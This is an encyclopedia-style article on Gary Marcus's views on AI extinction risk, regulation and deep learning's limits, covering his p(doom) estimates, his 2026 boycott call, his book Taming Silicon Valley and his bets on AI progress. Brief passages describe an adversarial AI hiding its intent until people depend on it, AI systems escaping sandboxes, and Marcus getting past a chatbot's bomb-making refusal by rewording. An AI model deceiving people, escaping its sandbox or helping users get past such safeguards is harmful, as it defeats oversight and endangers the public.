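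Marcus did not sign the extinction warning. In *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (Jammot, 2023), an interview with the news agency AFP, he said he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios were not very concrete. He was more worried that companies were building systems they could not control well, which posed many risks, "maybe not literally existential". He also asked why the executives who had signed were working on AI at all if they really believed it posed an existential risk.

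Marcus did find some AI disasters plausible. In one scenario he described, someone uses AI to manipulate financial markets, the victims wrongly blame Russia, and the dispute escalates into nuclear war. In the nearer term, he expected people who were better at spreading disinformation to win elections and then change the rules to keep power.

Marcus distinguishes catastrophe, which could kill a great many people and wreck institutions, from extinction, which leaves no survivors. People who focus on extinction consider the difference enormous, because survivors of a catastrophe can rebuild. The difference may matter much less to a government deciding whether to regulate AI, since a market panic that ends in nuclear war would be reason enough to act even if people survived.

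Signing the statement also did not require believing that extinction was likely, so a person who put the chance at 1 percent could have signed it. In March, Marcus had argued against neglecting a risk just because others ranked higher. Sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, he wrote, but doctors should still work on sepsis. By that reasoning he had no need to reject the statement. His comments to AFP were mostly about attention, which he thought society should give to concrete dangers rather than the more far-fetched scenarios.

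In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said governments and companies had to address both misuse and misinformation now and the possibility that later systems could threaten human existence. He compared this to preparing for pandemics before COVID-19. Marcus's "dress rehearsal" argument from two months earlier was similar. The more practical difference between the two documents was that executives could sign the extinction statement without changing what their companies did, whereas the pause letter asked companies to stop doing something.

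### Why his p(doom) rose

People in the field use "p(doom)" to mean their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Marcus uses it to mean only literal extinction, so his figures are lower than they would be under a broader definition.

In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus wrote that he would bet a lot on diminishing returns from language models but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He argued that even a 5 percent chance that he was wrong would justify starting at once on something like a global treaty, because treaties take a long time. This is close to Bostrom's argument for early work.

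In May 2025 Marcus debated Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast on AI extinction risk. Shapira presents the dispute in *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* as one between a p(doom) of about 50 percent and one below 1 percent. Marcus argued that people are genetically diverse, live all over the planet and are remarkably resourceful. He thought machines were unlikely to become malicious any time soon, and that people could eventually stop someone who attacked with a homemade biological weapon, though perhaps after great loss of life.

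Two months later his estimate had reached "maybe 3%". In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus attributed the change to Musk. When Musk's company xAI launched its model Grok 4, Musk said he expected AI to be good for humanity but had partly reconciled himself to the alternative, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". xAI was struggling to stop Grok from producing antisemitic and violent material, and Marcus inferred that the company aligned its models mainly by trial and error. Musk also hoped to build tens of billions of robots and had influence over governments and a large part of the world's information. Marcus concluded that a powerful and reckless person might accidentally release an AI that did terrible harm.

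This reasoning did not require Grok to be a superintelligence. Marcus had said in 2023 that power mattered more than intelligence, and in 2025 he raised his estimate because of who held the power. He still kept it low, partly because he thought Grok was "hardly smart enough to map out an effective world domination" and Musk had almost no chance of getting a billion robots within the decade. By that logic, his estimate should rise again if machines get better at planning.

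Three percent is also a very large risk by ordinary standards. With about eight billion people alive, a 3 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to 240 million expected deaths. An engineer who gave those odds for a bridge or a reactor would not get permission to build it. Marcus's forecast differs from Shapira's, but it would still support very strict regulation.

### The review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

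In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. Marcus reviewed the book for the Times Literary Supplement. He also wrote a short notice for his own readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, in which he advised them, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." He placed the truth somewhere between the physicist Max Tegmark, who had called the book "the most important book of the decade", and the New York Times, which had likened it to Scientology.

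In the review, Marcus again argued that humanity is resilient. He wrote that if machines tried to take over, people would fight back and might suffer casualties, but would not all die.

Safety advocates answer that humanity's resilience to natural threats is poor evidence that it could survive an intelligent opponent. Living on every continent protects a species from a disaster in one place, and genetic diversity helps it survive a single disease. An opponent that can plan could use several methods at once, look for survivors and change its approach when people resisted. It could also avoid provoking resistance until people depended on it.

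Marcus considers many such scenarios contrived, including Bostrom's machine that turns the universe into paper clips. His point about fighting back is somewhat persuasive for an AI only modestly more capable than people, because, as Pinker had pointed out, such a machine would need human cooperation. For a far more capable system, Marcus assumes that people would notice in time and could still win, which is what he needs to prove.

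Marcus therefore disagrees with the extinction warning mainly about how capable machines will become, and when. Shapira (2026) bases his prediction of extinction on three claims: that vastly superhuman AI is coming soon, that its makers will fail to align the first such systems, and that the outcome would be lethal even if they succeeded. Marcus accepts much of the second claim. He has written that nobody has a good plan for alignment, and his post about Grok approvingly quoted Yudkowsky on the industry's incompetence. His doubts about the technology apply mainly to the first claim. If vastly superhuman machines did arrive soon, his only remaining argument against extinction would be human resilience.

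### The call for a boycott

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on social media that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years above 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that prominent figures had given such warnings for years. Hinton had estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase covers many outcomes that people would survive, so his figure can't be directly compared with Hinton's or with Marcus's 3 percent.

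On 9 September, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) called on the public to stop using the technology, an idea he had suggested in his 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley*. He accepted that some of the insiders' alarm might be marketing and told readers not to worry much about extinction. "My p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high," he wrote. The dangers he listed were pathogens designed with AI, wars started or worsened by AI-generated disinformation, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure.

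The division between doom and dystopia isn't entirely clean, because existential risk includes more than extinction. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Someone with a low p(doom) in Marcus's sense can therefore still think existential risk is high, depending on how long they expect the dystopia to last.

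Marcus wanted a pause on what he called "incorrigible AI", meaning AI that people cannot trust or align with human values. Alignment researchers normally use "corrigible" more narrowly, for a system that lets people correct it or switch it off. Marcus's definition would cover every leading chatbot, because he regards all large language models as untrustworthy. He opposed a permanent ban, even on superintelligence, and would lift the restrictions once the labs had fixed the problems with their systems.

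| Proposal | What would stop | What could continue | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and Rempel Garner, February 2023 | Large-scale deployment of risky new AI | Research under safety and ethical rules | A working safety framework exists |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Products on the market and most research | At least six months |
| Marcus, September 2026 | Building, or at least deploying, incorrigible AI, and giving it internet access | AI that follows instructions reliably | Developers can ensure reliability and trustworthiness |

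The 2026 proposal was the broadest of these and did not depend on a system's level of capability. A regulator would still need a test for trustworthiness. Marcus suggested making determinism the central mission of research, meaning AI that follows instructions consistently, as older search engines and route planners do. He observed that none of those had ever unexpectedly hacked a website or escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing software. But route planners are safe largely because they can do little besides plan routes, and a consistent system is not necessarily trustworthy. A language model set to choose the most likely next word every time will tend to repeat its mistakes instead of varying them.

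Marcus answered the objection that a boycott in the West would leave China free to go ahead by writing, "It is time to make a deal with China." He also quoted the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued that if labs were building something they considered dangerous because China would build it anyway, they had better be very sure that China would. A deal would face the same problem of secret projects as the international agency Marcus had proposed in 2023. Thompson's point is still a good one, because a government that wants to stay in control has reason to fear a system it cannot control.

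Marcus called the boycott a last resort because he had lost faith in the US government. He had come away from the Senate optimistic in 2023, but Congress had put nothing substantial to a vote. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026), an Associated Press report, said that Amodei, Sam Altman and Musk all called for AI development to slow down within days of Coxon's resignation. Later that month President Trump, who had dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", signed an agreement that relied on voluntary steps by the companies.

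By 24 October Marcus thought it was not hard to argue that generative AI had done society more harm than good. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026), he listed fraud, disinformation, fake pornography, surveillance and a wave of hacks that some called "Black October". He acknowledged that AI had affected employment less than some had expected and that friends of his found it very useful for coding. He did not discuss science or medicine, where he had told AFP in 2023 that he saw potential.

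The hacks fit Marcus's general warning about giving AI power and access, but they fit his explanation of the danger less well. In the boycott post, he had insisted that the trouble with current machines was that they were too unreliable, not that they were "too smart". Unreliability explains why a chatbot invents a sexual harassment charge. But a system that can break into a well-defended computer is dangerous because it is good at the task, and making it more reliable would make it more useful to a criminal.

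## Taming Silicon Valley, Marcus's 2024 book on AI policy

In *Taming Silicon Valley*, a short book published by MIT Press in September 2024, Marcus expanded his Senate proposals into a full program for governing AI. He argued that generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound, was unreliable, and that the companies building it behaved less responsibly than they promised, exaggerated what it could do, and were gaining far too much power. Part I covers the technology and its harms, Part II covers the companies' influence over public opinion and policy, and Part III covers what citizens should demand.

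### The harms and the companies' methods

Marcus listed twelve immediate risks, including disinformation, market manipulation, defamation, fake pornography, cybercrime, discrimination and environmental damage. Extinction was not among them. Many of his examples were recent. Criminals had cloned the voices of people's relatives to fake kidnappings and demand ransoms. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got automated calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the primary.

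The evidence was better for harms such as fake kidnapping scams, where a family knows what it paid, than for effects on elections, which are much harder to establish. Marcus wrote that deepfakes, realistic fakes made with AI, might have decided Slovakia's 2023 election, because a leading candidate lost after the release of a fake recording in which he seemed to be planning to rig the vote. That doesn't show that the recording changed enough votes to affect the result. Marcus also cited an experiment by Maurice Jakesch, Mor Naaman and colleagues, in which people wrote with the help of a language model that favored one side of an issue. Their own views shifted toward that side, often without their noticing. This is better evidence that AI can sway people, though the experiment tested a writing assistant rather than an election campaign.

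*How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* (Marcus, 2024), an excerpt from Part II of the book, began with an example of hype. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to comment live on a person's drawings. Google had assembled the video from still images and dubbed it afterwards, but its share price briefly rose 5 percent. Other companies played down the dangers of AI. Michael Schwarz, Microsoft's chief economist, argued in May 2023 that governments should not regulate AI until it had done at least a thousand dollars' worth of damage. Marcus compared such arguments to the tobacco industry's demands for more proof that smoking caused cancer.

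He also accused executives of leaving out inconvenient facts. Altman had told the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI, but did not mention that he owned stock in Y Combinator, a startup investor with a stake in OpenAI.

Marcus thought companies used talk of doom in much the same way, to make their products sound more powerful, raise share prices and draw attention away from problems they couldn't solve, such as misinformation. His evidence, as in 2023, was that executives who signed the extinction statement had kept building AI. But an executive who sincerely feared AI might also keep building it if they expected a rival to build it anyway. The argument also does not apply to Hinton and Bengio, who signed the statement but had no chatbot to sell. In the same chapter, Marcus cited both as opponents of Meta's view that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would do no real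 harm.

### The eleven demands

Part III has a chapter on each of eleven demands, which Marcus thought should be non-negotiable:

1. Data rights: developers would need people's consent to train on their data and would have to pay them for it.
2. Privacy: users would know what companies did with their data, could refuse to let them collect it, and would share in any profits from it.
3. Transparency: companies would disclose their training data, their algorithms, the sources behind an answer, their environmental and labor practices, and how they run themselves.
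4. Liability: Congress would repeal Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from lawsuits over what users post, and would add fines and stricter product liability.
5. AI literacy: the public would learn what AI can do and when to distrust it.
6. Independent oversight: people outside the companies would examine their systems.
7. Layered oversight: the same system would have to pass several kinds of check.
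8. Incentives: the tax system would favor AI that benefits society.
9. An AI agency: a permanent expert body would adapt the rules as the technology changed.
10. International governance: a global agency would coordinate policy, once countries had learned to govern AI at home.
11. Research: governments would pay for work on more trustworthy kinds of AI.

*Publishers Weekly*'s review of *Taming Silicon Valley* praised Marcus's argument that the federal government should consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because AI would probably make some jobs obsolete.

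Marcus demanded labor disclosures because of cases like one in Kenya, where a contractor for OpenAI paid workers less than $2 an hour to screen disturbing material. He took the example from reporting in Time.

Paying for training data raises a technical problem. When Hendrix (2024) asked Marcus in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* why companies had done so little about the harms, Marcus said that a published list of training data might let someone work out whom to compensate, but that a model could not identify which works it had drawn on for a particular answer. When he and a colleague asked image generators for an Italian plumber, they got Nintendo's Mario. Users can recognize Mario, but one who unknowingly gets a copy of an obscure photographer's work could end up in court. A law could require a license fee for training without solving this problem, but a royalty for each use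 would require tracing the model's sources.

### Reviewing AI as regulators review medicines

Marcus called a new agency the best single thing Congress could provide, and he again used the FDA as his model. Senators leave it to the FDA's medical experts to study trial results and decide whether Wegovy, a weight-loss drug, is safe. The agency can also act faster than senators can.

Suppose a company wanted to sell employers a chatbot that screens job applications. Marcus told Hendrix that such a system might reject a ballet dancer who wanted to be a programmer, because few past programmers had been dancers. Under his plan, the company would have to test the risks and benefits before a wide release and submit the results in the kind of safety case that Marcus (2023) had described to senators. The agency's staff and outside scientists would then examine the evidence. They might ask how often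 the chatbot rejected qualified people, and whether it treated applications differently when only the applicant's name changed. The agency would decide whether to allow the release, and could ask for more data or safeguards first. After release, auditors would check how the chatbot treated real applicants, and the agency could order the company to withdraw it.

Chatbots are harder to test than medicines. A drug company usually seeks approval to treat a particular condition at a particular dose, so a trial can compare patients who took the drug with those who did not. The same language model can screen applicants, write computer code and advise a lonely teenager, and no trial could cover every use. An agency could approve uses one at a time, but that would be closer to what IBM proposed at the Senate hearing than to Marcus's proposal to review any product with a mass audience.

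Drug trials also measure what happens to the people who take the drug. A trial of voice-cloning software with volunteer users would miss the harm to someone who loses money to a cloned voice, because that person may never have used the software. Unlike a drug, a chatbot can become more dangerous depending on how a user words a request. Marcus got around a chatbot's restrictions on bomb-making instructions by changing the format of his question, and a reviewer cannot anticipate every such trick.

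Approval and recall are also harder for AI than for drugs. Developers revise their models frequently, whereas a pill stays the same after approval. The FDA has faced this problem with medical software, and in 2024 it finished guidance that lets manufacturers get certain future changes approved in advance. This approach is better suited to a program that reads X-rays than to a chatbot whose next version may have abilities that its makers did not foresee. A regulator can stop a company from offering a chatbot online, but it can't retrieve an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it.

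The comparison holds up best on the burden of proof. A drug company must show that its product is safe and effective before selling it. Schwarz's rule would let companies sell first and leave the public to prove the damage. Marcus's approach makes more sense where harm would be severe or hard to reverse. For a program that suggests dinner recipes, the cost of a review could easily exceed the benefit.

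### From better science to political pressure

In *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis treated untrustworthy AI mainly as a scientific problem. Five years later, Marcus still believed in a scientific remedy. He favored neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, code or logic, and near the end of Part III of *Taming Silicon Valley* he argued that an entirely different technical approach might be the best hope.

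By then he thought investment was keeping AI research on the wrong path. He told Hendrix that investors had probably put about $50 billion into scaling over two years, and that talented researchers had gone where the funding was. He compared the field to genetics in the 1920s, when scientists assumed that genes were made of protein and spent years looking for the right one. A better idea would not be enough if nobody would pay to develop it, so he wanted public funding for alternatives and laws that made unreliable AI less profitable.

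Marcus also saw the technical and moral problems as connected. He told Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, that large language models could not reliably follow instructions not to lie or discriminate. If he was wrong about that, or if scaling fixed it, the case for funding a different kind of AI would be weaker, but most of his other demands would still stand. People have an interest in the privacy of their data however capable the AI is, and a more capable system in the hands of a few companies would increase his worry about their power.

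The book's political strategy depends on the public. In the epilogue, which Kirkus Reviews quotes, Marcus proposed beginning with "one simple act", a boycott of generative AI companies that used artists' work "without compensation or consent". When Hendrix asked which company was ethical enough to use, Marcus said some small ones were, but none of the big ones. He did not use generative AI himself and had written the book without it. He thought six months without customers would push companies to improve, though he did not expect enough people to join the boycott.

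Marcus compared the boycott to refusing to fly until airlines could stop their planes from crashing. A passenger who refuses to board an unsafe plane protects their own life, but by Marcus's own account, much of the harm from generative AI falls on other people, such as artists and victims of fraud. A user who gives up a chatbot therefore loses its convenience and gets little of the boycott's benefit. This makes a boycott harder to organize and gives governments a reason to act instead. Marcus nevertheless called for a much broader boycott in 2026.

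### How reviewers received the book

In a favorable essay for the New York Review of Books, *The Coming Tech Autocracy*, the journalist Sue Halpern called the book a "short but mighty broadside". She liked the idea of an AI agency but did not think the United States would create an effective one. She argued that a Republican president would oppose it, and the Supreme Court had just weakened federal agencies by overturning the Chevron doctrine, under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Congress could reduce the legal problem by spelling out the agency's powers, but it would first have to agree on them. Marcus, too, told Hendrix that he did not expect Congress to act soon.

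Kirkus Reviews gave the book a starred review and approved of the boycott, but found some of the other proposals "more hopeful than realistic".

The sharpest criticism came from Michael Rosen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets. In the Washington Free Beacon's *AI in the Crosshairs*, he called many of Marcus's claims one-sided and poorly supported. Marcus had cited Gemini's pictures of Black American founding fathers as proof that nobody knew how to build reliable guardrails. Rosen replied that Google's staff had chosen bad guardrails and then corrected them. He also saw little evidence that deepfakes were worse for politics than the distortions people have always produced. Rosen has a point about elections, where Marcus's evidence was thin. The Gemini case shows that companies can fix mistakes, but Google fixed this one only after the public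 found it, which is why Marcus wants tests before release.

Rosen preferred standards written and enforced by industry associations, and he warned that large companies welcome government rules that keep out smaller rivals. Marcus had rejected voluntary standards in the book because "the fox can't guard the henhouse". Against the claim that regulation hurts small firms, he had quoted Stuart Russell's remark that sandwich shops face far more regulation than AI companies and still open by the thousands. In The Deep View's *Gary Marcus on fighting for a positive AI future*, Marcus called it a "lie" that regulation and innovation are opposites, and pointed out that drug companies had not given up because of the FDA. The drug example shows that an industry can keep operating under strict rules, but it doesn't resolve Rosen's worry about competition, since a large drug company can afford a long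 approval process more easily than a small one.

Jewell, in *Book Commentary*, argued from the left that Marcus's rules would in practice serve those who already had power, and that he had ignored public apathy. Appeals to the rights of artists might not move people who were used to pirating software and trading their privacy for convenience. Halpern cited surveys in which more than 70 percent of Americans wanted safety standards for AI and 83 percent did not trust its developers to act responsibly. Jewell and Halpern can both be right, because people may support a policy in a survey and still vote on other issues. Marcus told Hendrix that legislation would come only if voters treated technology policy as seriously as immigration or the economy.

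### The demands and the law by late 2026

By late 2026, the European Union had adopted measures similar to most of those Marcus demanded, although several of its laws were older than his book. Its AI Act took effect in August 2024, a month before the book came out. The United States relied more on state laws and on general rules that predated generative AI. Congress did address one of the harms he described with the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent.

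| Demand | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Data rights | No AI-specific duty to get consent or pay; courts apply copyright law | Copyright owners can opt out of commercial data mining; no general right to payment |
| Privacy | State laws, but no general federal law | General Data Protection Regulation |
| Transparency | California laws on training data and safety plans | AI Act requires summaries of training data |
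| Liability | Mostly general state law; Section 230 remains | 2024 directive extends product liability to software |
| AI literacy | 2025 executive order on AI education | AI Act, as passed, told companies to train staff who use AI |
| Independent oversight | Federal testing, largely by agreement with companies | AI Office can evaluate models and appoint outside experts |
| Layered oversight | In some sectors, such as FDA review of medical AI | AI Act provides for checks before sale and incident reports for some systems |
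| Incentives | No tax break tied to AI's social benefit | None at EU level |
| AI agency | No dedicated regulator | AI Office, within the European Commission |
| International governance | Signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty in 2024 | Signed the same treaty |
| Research | Grants and shared computing for academics | Research grants |

Even in Europe, makers of general-purpose chatbots did not need the kind of regulatory approval that drug companies need before releasing a product. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Under the Act, the AI Office can investigate these developers and restrict a model or order its withdrawal. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the Act lets the developer carry out the required assessment itself.

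## Marcus's predictions about the limits of deep learning

Marcus wanted public money for other kinds of AI because he expected the existing kind to run into limits. He has made three separate predictions about those limits:

1. Scaling will bring smaller and smaller improvements.
2. Language models will go on hallucinating and making errors that users cannot foresee.
3. Language models will not become AGI by themselves.

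Some of Marcus's predictions could be right even if others are wrong, though people often argue about them as if they were a single claim. A model can improve quickly and still invent facts, and a company could reach AGI by adding something to a language model that had itself stopped improving.

### The essay about the wall

Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022, is more cautious than its title. He wrote that the field "may already be running into scaling limits". He was arguing against a 2020 paper in which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models improved in a regular way as they got more data and computing power. Kaplan's team measured loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next word. Marcus objected that predicting words is not the same as understanding them. He also argued that such "scaling laws" were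 only observations, like the long trend of improving computer chips, and might stop holding. He cited research from DeepMind and elsewhere in which models larger than GPT-3 began to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

Nobody disputed that adding computing power brought diminishing returns in prediction. In Kaplan's paper, loss, which measures prediction error, was proportional to computing power raised to a power of about −0.05. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore cut the loss by about 11 percent. The dispute was over whether such small gains in prediction would keep producing large gains in ability.

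Marcus was already proposing neurosymbolic AI as the remedy. A symbolic rule such as x = y + 2 works for every value of y, including values nobody has tried. He argued that a neural network, which learns from examples, often does poorly on cases unlike them. His best evidence came from a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by a score of three to one.

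### Counting trophies

In June 2022 Marcus got into a dispute with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Marcus often published simple questions that language models got wrong. In January 2020 he had given GPT-2 the start of a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, and GPT-2 gave the total as "five trophies". In August 2020 he and Davis published similar failures by GPT-3. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

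Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, put the same prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. It correctly counted three trophies and did not say that anyone died from drinking grape juice. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, it got five to seven right, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. Alexander gave it four and a half points out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. He concluded that larger models usually fixed the failures on Marcus's lists within a year or two, and expected this to continue. He granted that Marcus might still be right that such models lacked something essential to intelligence, but thought none of the examples showed it.

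In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied that the examples were samples of general weaknesses in physical, social and practical reasoning, and that these weaknesses remained after the examples were fixed. OpenAI had never given him and Davis proper access to GPT-3, so they had tried only about 150 prompts through someone else's account. He also suggested that the published examples might have entered the training data. Davis found that Alexander had retested only questions that the older model got wrong, so he could detect improvements but not new mistakes. When Davis ran the full set, the improvement was smaller and some answers had become worse.

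Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. If language models ever stopped being weak at understanding the world on their own, he wrote, "I can retire". Alexander declined because he also expected GPT-4 to make mistakes. In a second reply, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus complained that Alexander had wrongly said he had claimed the failures proved statistical AI was a dead end. Pinker, who joined the exchange, also doubted that larger models would avoid such blunders.

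Alexander was right about the examples. In 2023 one reader gave GPT-4 all fifteen prompts and got correct answers, although the prompts had been public for years by then. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) pointed out that GPT-5 solved even harder problems, and that an internal OpenAI model had since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. But Marcus would have easily won his bet on GPT-4. Their forecasts were compatible, because Alexander said old errors would disappear and Marcus said people could find new ones. Marcus had conceded that breaking a model might eventually take three paragraphs instead of one. By 2026 it often took a much longer task.

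### Seven predictions for GPT-4

In *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*, published on Christmas Day 2022, Marcus guaranteed that "minds will be blown" by OpenAI's next model, then made seven predictions, most of them about flaws that would remain. The model would make foolish errors that were hard to predict. Its reasoning would be unreliable, especially in long scenarios, and it would not give dependable medical advice. It would hallucinate often. Programmers could not reliably connect its output to other software. It would not be AGI or reliably aligned with human values. Last, he predicted that AGI, when it came, would need more structure and built-in knowledge than language models have, and that within a decade the field would shift from pure scaling to combining these models with other techniques.

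OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Marcus was right about its errors, reasoning, hallucinations and alignment, and right that it was not AGI. His prediction about other software was the least accurate. Connecting GPT-4 to databases and applications took care, but developers soon did it routinely, and by 2026 AI agents worked for hours by running programs and reading the results. The shift to other techniques began well within the decade he had given it. In 2024 OpenAI introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, a method that goes beyond predicting text on a larger scale.

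Most of the seven predictions had no threshold. "A significant number" of stupid errors could describe a model that fails one question in three or one in 300. In 2025 Marcus replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5", trimmed a few lines and republished the essay to show that the same problems remained. But this also shows how loosely he had worded the predictions, since all of them could stay true even after a large improvement.

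### Diminishing returns and GPT-5

In April 2024, Marcus's *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* disputed a claim by the business professor Ethan Mollick that AI capabilities were doubling every 5 to 14 months. Marcus pointed out that the study Mollick cited had found that models needed less computing over time to reach a given level of performance, but had not measured how fast performance was improving.

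By November, Marcus thought the matter was settled. In *CONFIRMED*, he quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said that companies kept adding chips at the same rate without getting the same improvements in intelligence. He also cited Amir Efrati, an editor at The Information, who had written that progress was slowing with OpenAI's forthcoming Orion model. In a 2025 commentary for Fortune, Marcus recalled that Altman had answered the 2022 essay with "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic."

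An investor's remark and a report about an unreleased model were weak evidence for a general law. But they fit what happened to Orion, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, a very expensive model whose gains disappointed many users. Although one kind of scaling was slowing down, OpenAI had already started another. Its new reasoning models did better when they used more computation on each question.

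At the start of 2025, Marcus published *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, which sorted his forecasts by confidence. With high confidence, he predicted that there would be no AGI that year, although Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of it. He was also highly confident that hallucinations and reasoning errors would continue and that AI agents would be unreliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses. With medium confidence, he expected neurosymbolic AI to become much more prominent. With low confidence, he said there might still be no model that most people considered as big an advance as the name GPT-5 implied.

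OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Altman compared using it to talking with a PhD-level expert in any subject. In *GPT-5*, Marcus called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". It answered several of his questions correctly during an hour of testing, but it failed badly with images, and others found that it still broke the rules of chess. He admitted that one of his forecasts was wrong, because he had assumed OpenAI would save the name for something remarkable. Many people shared his disappointment. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport found the model slightly better than its predecessors for some purposes and worse for others, and noted that more than 4,000 users had petitioned OpenAI to bring back an older one.

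Marcus drew a much larger conclusion, that "pure scaling simply isn't the path to AGI". He relied partly on a new study from Arizona State University, which found that step-by-step reasoning broke down on problems unlike the training examples. The researchers tested small models they had trained themselves, so the study was weak evidence about GPT-5. Marcus also explained what he meant by a wall: "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." Under that definition, progress elsewhere cannot refute the claim as long as one old weakness remains.

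In December 2025 Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for the year as correct. Several were safe, since few people expected hallucinations to vanish within a year, but he was right about AGI when Musk was wrong. For 2026 he predicted that AGI would not arrive that year or in 2027, that household robots would remain mostly demonstrations, and that work on neurosymbolic AI and on models of the world would increase. He expected to be less accurate this time because researchers had become more open to new ideas and might make real progress.

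### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus's most precise forecast is a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which the two published on 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Marcus wins and Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Each man also promised to donate his own stake if he won. As an ordinary wager, the bet would make sense for Brundage only if he thought his chance of winning was above 91 percent, and the two men said the odds reflected his confidence, not doubt on Marcus's part. On the Metaculus forecasting page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters at one point collectively gave Marcus an 83 percent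 chance.

A panel of judges that both men accept will decide. A task counts if AI could do it at a modest cost, such as a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of a person's work, even if nobody has tried. Some tailoring to a task is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count. They left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and narrowed the task on mathematical proofs after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The AI must translate the proofs in 20 papers into a form that a computer can check, and get all 20 right. This task covers only proofs that build on mathematics already in formal libraries.

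At the end of 2025, Marcus thought that no system had done more than four of the tasks, and that perhaps no system had done any. The judges have not yet decided, so the statuses below are estimates based on what AI systems had done by December 2026.

| Task | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Undecided: plausible, but needs a test on unseen films for invented details |
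| Answer questions about a new novel beyond its literal text | Probably within reach: models can take in a whole novel at once |
| Write engaging obituaries without obvious hallucinations | Undecided: the prose is easier than the accuracy |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Undecided: strong results on small unfamiliar games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Undecided: software can check citations, but the model must also use the cases properly |
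| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Undecided: large programs are feasible, but "bug-free" is a very high standard |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little human help | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little human help | Not shown |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discoveries with little human help | Undecided: a mathematical proof is the best candidate |
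| Translate proofs into a form a computer can check | Probably within reach: models have written much larger formal proofs |

ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the result in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks. Even if it does seven of them, he still needs it to produce a prizewinning book, a prizewinning screenplay or a Nobel-caliber discovery. Marcus could therefore win because AI writes mediocre screenplays, which would be little evidence about whether it can reason. A win for Brundage would be more informative, because both men agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

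### The pace of progress in 2026

Progress sped up after Marcus's verdict on GPT-5. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. This length is the model's time horizon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. It had been about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

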